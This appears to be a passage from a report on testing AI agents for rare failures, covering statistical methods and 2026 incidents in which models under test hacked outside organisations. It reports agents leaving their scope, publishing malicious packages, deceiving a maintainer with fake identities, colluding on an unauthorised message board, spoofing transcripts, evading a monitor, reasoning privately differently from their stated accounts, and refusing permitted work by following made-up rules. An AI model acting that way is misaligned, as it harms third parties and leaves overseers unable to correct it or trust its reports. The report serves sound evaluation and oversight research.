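The rule of three assumes that the tester knows nothing about where failures occur. A tester who does know can test those conditions first. For the patching agent, the tester could break the backup system, give two servers the same name, or start a run with one of the three database servers already down. A few dozen runs of this kind may reveal more faults than thousands of ordinary weekends.

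However, the share of failures in such tests is not the failure rate in use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) observe that automated red teaming finds where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are under ordinary inputs. Passing a stress test is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a bridge. Engineers can infer that a bridge that holds twice its intended load will hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because failures come from particular combinations of events. For example, an agent may handle ten failed patches well and still mishandle one unusual login message.

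Importance sampling uses deliberately difficult tests to estimate how often an agent will fail in use. The tester runs some situations more often than they occur in use, then gives their results proportionally less weight. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. Suppose a database server is already down in 1 weekend in 1,000, and the agent then causes an outage 5 percent of the time. Ordinary testing would produce about one such outage in 20,000 runs. If the tester instead starts 200 runs with a server down, about ten will end in an outage. Dividing that 5 percent by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 20,000. But the tester has to know how often a server is down in use, and the calculation covers only this cause of outages.

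Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes some 10 million ordinary samples. They automated the search for difficult cases with a program that learned which values in arithmetic problems caused errors and sampled those more often, which reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. Three models that all scored above 99.9 percent differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4. The method worked because the researchers could list every variable in the problem and check every answer, which is rarely possible for an agent with a broad goal.

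Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity, rather than its inputs, to make harmful answers more frequent. They sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original would give harmful answers. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed why one attempt per request is not enough. When given 313 harmful requests once each, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

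The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, and the researchers tried it only on single answers. For a run with many steps, the weight is the product of the correction factors for every step. If each action in a 2,000-step run is 1 percent more likely in the unsafe version, the run gets a weight of about 1 in 440 million. A few runs with unusually large weights could then dominate the estimate.

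### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even if no test fails, some may come closer to failing than others, and the closest cases provide information about rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close a query comes to failing by its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 0.1 percent chance will usually look safe in a single trial.

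After estimating this probability p for every query in a test set, the researchers convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit this line and extend it to rarer queries. With 1,000 queries, they can observe the worst 1 in 1,000 and use the line to predict the worst 1 in 100,000.

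They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst query, 72 percent of forecasts across all settings were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. In most of these experiments, they measured harm as the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. They also forecast power-seeking choices with good accuracy, but in multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

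The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, and the queries in both came from the same source. A new kind of customer could therefore invalidate a forecast, as could a hazard with no near misses in the test set. For example, if no test network contains a folder that links to live files, we can't use the ten highest scores to predict how the agent would treat one.

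Angell and colleagues later removed one shortcut in the earlier work by replacing the fixed harmful sentences with estimates for any answer that a judge model labels harmful. They used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent, with good results. However, the requests again came from a single source.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make the test sample more realistic. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent after release, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. Among those involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was correct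 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation's rate estimates were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

The largest error was for a type of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools whose behaviour depends on outside conditions. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Agents depend on tools like these much more than chatbots do, and the main forecasts excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent.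 The preregistered threshold for detecting new misbehaviour was about 0.003 percent, the same as the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations without a case.

### Using evidence from before the test

A maker usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as records from an earlier version, a similar agent or years of work by the same team. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence, expressed as a prior probability, with the test results. Suppose the earlier evidence is equivalent to 2,700 clean runs. Another 300 clean runs bring the total to 3,000, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The 300 runs alone could not support that rate. But nine-tenths of the evidence then comes from the prior, so the claim is only as strong as the argument that the earlier system resembles the new one.

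Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning but doubt that it can justify extreme claims. They wrote that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed, and that a good record adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first eight projects, an observer with no other information should give the ninth a 90 percent chance of success. They also found that to expect a million hours of operation after only 1,000 hours of testing, someone must essentially have believed in the million hours before the testing began.

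Expert opinion can supply a prior, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to remain important because certainty is rarely available (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). But the expert's remaining doubt can matter more than the claim. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, but has no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. If the expert is wrong, the agent might fail every time, so the probability that the next run fails could be as high as about 1 percent.

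### Weighting failures by severity

A failure rate gives every failure the same weight, even though a deleted database does far more harm than a misfiled ticket. Testers can compare failures by multiplying the probability of each by its cost. If an agent makes a 20-euro refund error in 1 run in 100, the expected loss is 20 cents per run. If it destroys data worth 500,000 euros in 1 run in 100,000, the expected loss is 5 euros per run. Testers should therefore worry more about the deletion, but showing that it happens less often than that would take about 300,000 clean runs.

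Testers can also use severity to find rare failures if it has degrees. Eshra and colleagues found the worst tenth of responses, generated more inputs like those that caused them, and repeated these steps. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. Their inputs came from an artificial distribution, though, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a scale on which responses become gradually worse, such as output length. An agent may show no intermediate behaviour before deleting a database.

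A company can reduce the number of test runs it needs by limiting the damage a failure can cause. If the payment system blocks every refund above 100 euros and allows only one refund per run, a 1 percent failure rate costs at most 1 euro per run on average. The company may accept that after 300 clean runs, but it then has to verify that the agent cannot get around the limit.

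## What pre-release tests caught and missed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during safety tests at several developers and at the UK's AISI. Most of these tests were designed to measure how well the agents could hack, not whether they would stay within their authorised scope. Other tests that year did measure whether agents stayed in scope, and OpenAI shelved a release after one set of results.

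### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each happened in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. The same outside supplier built all four exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. As is usual in tests of hacking skill, the models ran without the filters that block such activity in released products.

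The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, it identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public Python software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped after concluding that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise because it could no longer reach its target. It could not end the run and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

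Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. This search missed a group of transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

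This is good evidence that such attacks were rare in Anthropic's testing and training, although the reviewer was a Claude model. Anthropic also found that another of its automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The big search did find that incident, but it could have missed an unknown case with similar reasoning.

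The July search found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This average is a poor measure of the models' behavior, because four of the six runs came from a single exercise whose fictional target had a real namesake. The rate in that exercise was probably far higher.

### What the earlier tests left out

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that behaviour could depart this severely from what its developers intended. The audits had found milder forms of this misalignment. Anthropic had reported that Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical, and that Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. The tests had therefore revealed the kind of failure, but not how much harm it could cause.

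The company had never tested a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. These conditions are more dangerous together than apart. An agent has little reason to leave the scope if it can solve its task there, even when it's unclear whether the environment is real. But when it has to choose between giving up and leaving the scope, that uncertainty gives it a justification for leaving. The exercises created this combination by accident in three of the four incidents, because the model had trouble reaching its intended target.

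An agent could pass one checklist test for ambiguous surroundings and another for impossible tasks without ever facing both problems at once. Anthropic's standard pre-release testing now includes a test that combines them. The company is also adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of steps and groups of agents. According to thezvi's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the report that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 in November has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content in package registries. These additions cover failures that have already happened, and Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain.

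Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. The original tests may therefore have detected a real difference that was too small to distinguish from chance.

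### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning alone. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

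Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, but it rarely did so while working on the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions.

The July post had also presented the internal research model's decision to stop as encouraging, based on a single run. When Anthropic later replayed that run from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack.

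Closing the internet connection would solve the problem if only the environment was at fault, but if the models were also at fault, they may behave similarly elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* favours the environment as the explanation and describes a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one supplier built all four exercises. That accounts for the open connection, but not for why models continued after seeing evidence that their targets were real.

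Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account because the company published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement's first term is eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

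### The UK institute's July runs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says AISI deliberately enabled internet access for its late July tests, as was then standard in its tests of hacking skill. Agents left their scope in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

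Anthropic called the deception of the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). This counts as a miss for the company's pre-release testing because some customers already had the model when AISI discovered the behaviour. A limited group of approved US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 by 30 June, after a suspension, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI made its discovery four weeks later.

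AISI's discovery was also partly luck. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within about an hour, but the institute had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. If the agent's traffic had looked ordinary, the tests might have produced only a score for hacking skill, with the deception unnoticed until someone read the transcripts.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid outsiders, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. The misconfigured prompts, which seemed to rule out any permitted solution, probably also encouraged the agents to go outside their scope. However, AISI says the prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also left their scope in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

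### A group of about 1,200 agents

In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days, without payment, and published its account on 26 August. OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI deleted the board, the agents created another and resumed their collaboration.

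Testing one agent at a time can miss this in two ways. First, a failure too rare to show up in testing can still be likely when many agents are running. After 300 clean single-agent runs, the failure rate could still be just below 1 percent, which would mean about 12 failures among 1,200 agents. Even if only 1 agent in 1,000 would start an attack by itself, the chance that at least one of 1,200 does so is about 70 percent.

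The agents also influence one another. If one posts a plan on a shared board, the others receive it as input, and an agent that would never have devised the plan may help carry it out. A single-agent test doesn't measure this influence unless the tester supplies similar messages. METR's figures don't show how many of the 700 would have attacked alone, so they can't separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of communication between them.

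AISI observed a smaller version of this in runs it had meant to keep separate. One agent, whose accounts later agents reused, had also left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge. Anthropic's four incidents each involved only one agent.

The Hugging Face case also gives testers reason to rely less on transcripts. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so anyone who judged those runs by their transcripts alone could have reached the wrong conclusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's statement that the agents wanted the solutions to a benchmark, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked. METR depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence, which limits how independent its account can be.

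### Failures that tests caught

The clearest problem that OpenAI's tests caught was in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. The company shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

Rejecting an agent takes far fewer runs than approving one. If an agent leaves its scope in 10 of 100 representative runs, the 95 percent interval for its failure rate is about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. That is enough to reject it for a product that allows at most one failure in 1,000 runs, but approving it would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A modest set of tests can therefore be very useful for rejecting unsafe agents, provided that it includes the right situations and the company acts on the result. OpenAI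 itself decided whether to act on the result.

AISI tested how often the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked systems outside its scope. The tests ran entirely in simulation, so the agent could not reach real targets, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, a pre-release version completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which places malicious code in software that other people install. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent.

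The simulation seems consistent with the July tests, at least for the older model. GPT-5.6 Sol left its scope in 1 of 35 runs on the live internet, which gives an interval of about 0.5 to 14.5 percent for the rate. This is only a rough check because the two tests counted different actions. The result for GPT-6 Astra did not prevent the model's release. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and AISI published the result on 28 September.

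Tests also caught the opposite fault, in which an agent does too little. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports these figures, along with user complaints about unfinished tasks. An Anthropic representative said that Claude sometimes follows rules it has made up so strictly that it refuses permitted actions. The complaints and the test results may have different causes, since Anthropic observed the excessive caution in earlier models too. If a test counts only harmful actions, an agent that stopped early would get full marks even if it left 200 of 400 servers unpatched.

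### Why the tests missed these failures

Four causes account for most of the misses, and several of them often contributed to the same incident.

| Cause | Where it contributed | What a better test would include |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scenario | Anthropic had not combined ambiguous surroundings with an impossible task. AISI had not expected agents to deceive outsiders. | Combinations of conditions, including tasks with no permitted solution |
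| Unstated scope | Anthropic's prompts did not list the permitted systems. AISI's did not rule out contact with outsiders. | A written scope, and a check of each action against it |
| Faulty environment | Anthropic's exercises had an accidental internet connection. Some of AISI's prompts were wrong. | A check of the network and the task before the first run |
| Number of agents | About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages. Some of AISI's agents reused one another's work. | Groups of realistic size with realistic ways to communicate |

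Adding missing scenarios is the hardest of these repairs because someone has to think of them first. AISI's simulated supply-chain test resembled what Mythos 5 had attempted in July, so the institute knew about this kind of failure by September. Anthropic did not find the first of its own incidents until late July, so its earlier audits could not draw on them.

A written scope takes less work, and it also gives the tester a standard for judging what counts as a failure. In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained the scope clearly. Experience with released agents suggests that instructions help less than Anthropic thought. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had written instructions against destructive commands.

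The faulty environments put outsiders at risk, but they also revealed the behaviour. If Anthropic's exercises had been sealed as intended, the models would have failed to reach outside systems, and nobody would have learned how they act when they succeed. Testers need to repair the isolation, but to avoid losing this information they also need to build a realistic simulation of the outside world, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra.

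Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with different causes: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, the common problem was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Anthropic's incidents support this view. They occurred in evaluations of the kind it regularly runs before a release, so the transcripts already contained evidence that its audits lacked, but nobody read the January transcript for about seven months.

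### Whether the incidents say anything about released products

A developer could object that the conditions were artificial, because the testers had switched off safeguards, told the agents to attack something and, in many cases, made mistakes in the set-up. AISI accepts much of this, saying that the conditions do not reflect public use of these models, that it observed few events, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, so tests of capable agents do not routinely lead to this behaviour.

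Anthropic also checked whether the safeguards in its products would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that its filters against hacking would have blocked all three. The filters triggered early, partly because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Routine maintenance contains far fewer signs of hacking for a filter to detect, so this result doesn't show whether the filters would stop a reckless agent in a company's database.

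A more general safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviews proposed actions before they take effect. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that the safeguard would have stopped two of the three attacks. The safeguards would have reduced the harm considerably, though less reliably when an attack looked like a normal exercise.

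The faulty set-ups are a weaker basis for the objection, because companies make similar mistakes. PocketOS's agent found an access token with far broader permissions than the task required, and Amazon blames a misconfigured role for the Kiro interruption. Both agents were doing ordinary technical work. Many real networks are misconfigured, so a product that is safe only in a correctly configured one would cause accidents.

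Other evidence comes from outside these hacking tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving fabricated results or attempts to hide what the agent had done. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, during monitored internal use. In later simulations, Anthropic also found Mythos 5 trying to get past boundaries in ordinary software tasks.

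The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported similar problems in models from other providers in simulated versions of AISI's July evaluation, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

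AISI (2026) also addresses the argument that an agent did no wrong if it thought its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 often gave this reason in the simulations, with invalid justifications, and in July it had reasoned the same way about real people. Its claim that a target is simulated is therefore poor evidence that it would spare a real one. AISI recommends that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It says this matters beyond testing because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

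The objection does hold for the rates. An agent that attacks outside systems in 29.2 percent of hacking simulation runs without safeguards will not do so at that rate in office jobs. The rate there could be thousands of times lower, and we can't calculate it from the reports of deleted databases because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

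## Whether an agent behaves under test as it does in use

A test result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. An agent acts on what it believes its situation to be, so its test results predict its behavior in use only if the two situations are the same, or at least seem the same to the agent.

An agent can pass a test and then fail in use because the simulation differs from the real setting. The assistant OpenClaw handled Summer Yue's test mailbox correctly and then deleted messages from her real one. Nobody has suggested that OpenClaw recognised the test, so a difference between the two mailboxes is the likelier cause.

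The other cause is that the model recognises the test. Suppose a tester copies a company's 400 servers perfectly but names them "target-001" to "target-400", and every log begins on the same morning. The names and dates don't affect whether a patch works, but the agent could infer from them that nobody depends on these servers. The tester has to remove the signs that the servers are artificial, usually without knowing which of them the model responds to.

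Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can distort the result in either direction. If the model infers that its environment isn't real, it may take risks it would avoid on a live network, and the test then overstates the danger. If it infers that someone is assessing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test understates the danger.

Agents can also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment.

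### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental OpenAI training run. A measurement of one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

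Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether someone was testing it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. These are the situations where testers most need to know what the model would do unobserved. The 29 percent figure comes from a different model and different tests than the earlier figures, so it doesn't show that the earlier rise continued.

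A test result can be unusable if the agent often recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replays of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Asking it directly doesn't solve this, because the answer depends on the wording and on who the model thinks will read it. When Anthropic paused the transcript of Mythos 5's attack on the Python registry and asked whether its actions could cause real harm, the model acknowledged that they could in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, Mythos Preview sometimes continued a sabotage already under way. In 65 percent of those cases, its private reasoning differed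 from the account it presented, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier models.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check it for signs that the model recognizes a test. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19 percent) the tool found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can include fabricated details.

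### Replaying a real transcript

Evaluators can avoid some signs that a test is artificial by starting from the transcript of a real incident. In a method called resampling, they cut the transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. They can also edit the evidence before the cut, for example by adding a genuine security certificate, and compare how often the model takes the harmful action with and without the edit. A second model usually simulates the outside tools, so that nothing reaches the internet.

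Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output described it as real from about 11 to 88 percent. With or without those signs, the model acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in about 45 percent of replays. It abandoned its original route only after the researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

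The timing of a warning mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model received before acting, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped 40 percent of the time. Anthropic calls this momentum. A short test could miss it. In a patching job of several thousand tool calls, an instruction given on Friday evening would be far back in the history by Sunday.

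Replays of AISI's July incident gave a similar result. Infobae reports that the model attacked in 83 percent of replays, but in only 13 percent when Anthropic edited its notes before the attack began to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real made little difference, and the model stopped in 5 percent of replays instead of 2 percent.

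AISI's researchers made their edits in a compaction summary, the condensed history that a harness substitutes for a long transcript so the model can keep working. They cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate copies, they instead asked the model about the maintainer and the scope. After about four of these edits, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays (95 percent interval of about 4 to 30 percent).

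An evaluator who only questioned Mythos 5 about the edited situation would have rated it well. The gap between answers and actions also appeared in five of the six other models that AISI tested, but it depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in only three models. A questionnaire on safe conduct is therefore poor evidence of what an agent will do several hours into a difficult task.

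### Why newer models attacked less

In September, Anthropic built a full simulation of a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent. In October, Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

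XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the fall was caused by better training or by awareness of being evaluated. According to Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026), Anthropic doubts that awareness explains it. AISI considers the cause unclear, because in its evaluations the newer Anthropic models far more often talked about being evaluated.

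Anthropic's September analysis contains some evidence that training was the cause. Biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it further on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training. However, that evaluation is itself a test, and alignment exercises resemble alignment tests, so this training could have made the models better at recognising tests.

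The September simulation also gives a reason to doubt that awareness of a simulation alone made the newer models behave well. Whenever they took a harmful action, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. For awareness to explain the fall, the models would probably have to recognise that the simulation was a test of their conduct. AISI did find such recognition and says it generally leads models not to attack. After reading transcripts by hand, its researchers thought it might explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which produced no attacks for them to analyse.

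A simple calculation shows how common such recognition would have to be. Let a be the share of replays in which a newer model recognises the test. Suppose it never attacks in those replays, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. Its attack rate would then be:

83% × (1 − a)

To bring this down to 13 percent, a would have to be about 84 percent, and to explain the September fall from 80 to 30 percent, about 63 percent. If the model sometimes attacks despite recognising the test, both figures must be higher. The measured rates of 20.6 and 29 percent are much lower, which favours Anthropic's view that awareness isn't the whole explanation. But those rates come from other models and other tests, and they may miss cases where the model recognised the test without saying so. The evidence best fits a mixture of both causes, in unknown proportions.

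### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest check is to count attacks only in replays where the model doesn't mention a test. If the newer models still attack rarely in these replays, better training looks like a more likely explanation than test awareness. But this comparison is unreliable, because a model may recognise the test without mentioning it. A cautious model may also be more inclined both to wonder about its situation and to refuse, so the awareness may accompany the refusal without causing it.

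A better experiment would change only the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers could tell Mythos 5, at the same point in the transcript, that someone is assessing its conduct. If it still attacked in about 83 percent of replays, awareness would be an unlikely explanation for the newer models' restraint. If the rate fell to 13 percent, awareness could account for the whole difference, though this wouldn't prove that it did.

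For the newer models, researchers could do the opposite and weaken the internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test, then see whether the attacks return. If the attack rate rose back to about 80 percent, that would mean the models had improved mainly in how they behave under observation. Researchers would also have to weaken some unrelated activity by the same amount in a control group, since any such interference can make a model behave strangely.

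Developers could test the training explanation by training two versions of a model that differ only in the new alignment exercises. If the version with the exercises attacked less even when both were equally aware of being tested, the exercises would explain the difference. Only the developer can train such versions, and outsiders need its permission to access a model's internals. Even ordinary access before release isn't guaranteed. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI.

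### Limits of replays

A replay measures what a model does after reaching a certain point, not how often it gets there. Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of replays from one point in the October analysis, but took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 9 of its 43 original runs. To estimate how often an agent will cause harm in use, a tester has to take each point from which harm could follow, multiply the rate of harm in replays by the probability of reaching that point, and add up the results, but nobody knows these probabilities for a broad goal.

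The starting point also affects comparisons between models. When a newer model continues a transcript from Mythos 5, it starts from a plan it might never have made. This could inflate its attack rate, since Anthropic found that models tend to continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript. In AISI's replays, which began with the malicious code ready to submit, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently. The range of 0 to 13 percent in Anthropic's replays therefore depends on where the replays started as well as on the models.

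Short replays also leave it uncertain whether a model would eventually stop. In replays of up to ten actions from the point where Anthropic's internal research model had ended its real attack, the model stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If a model that continues once tends to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

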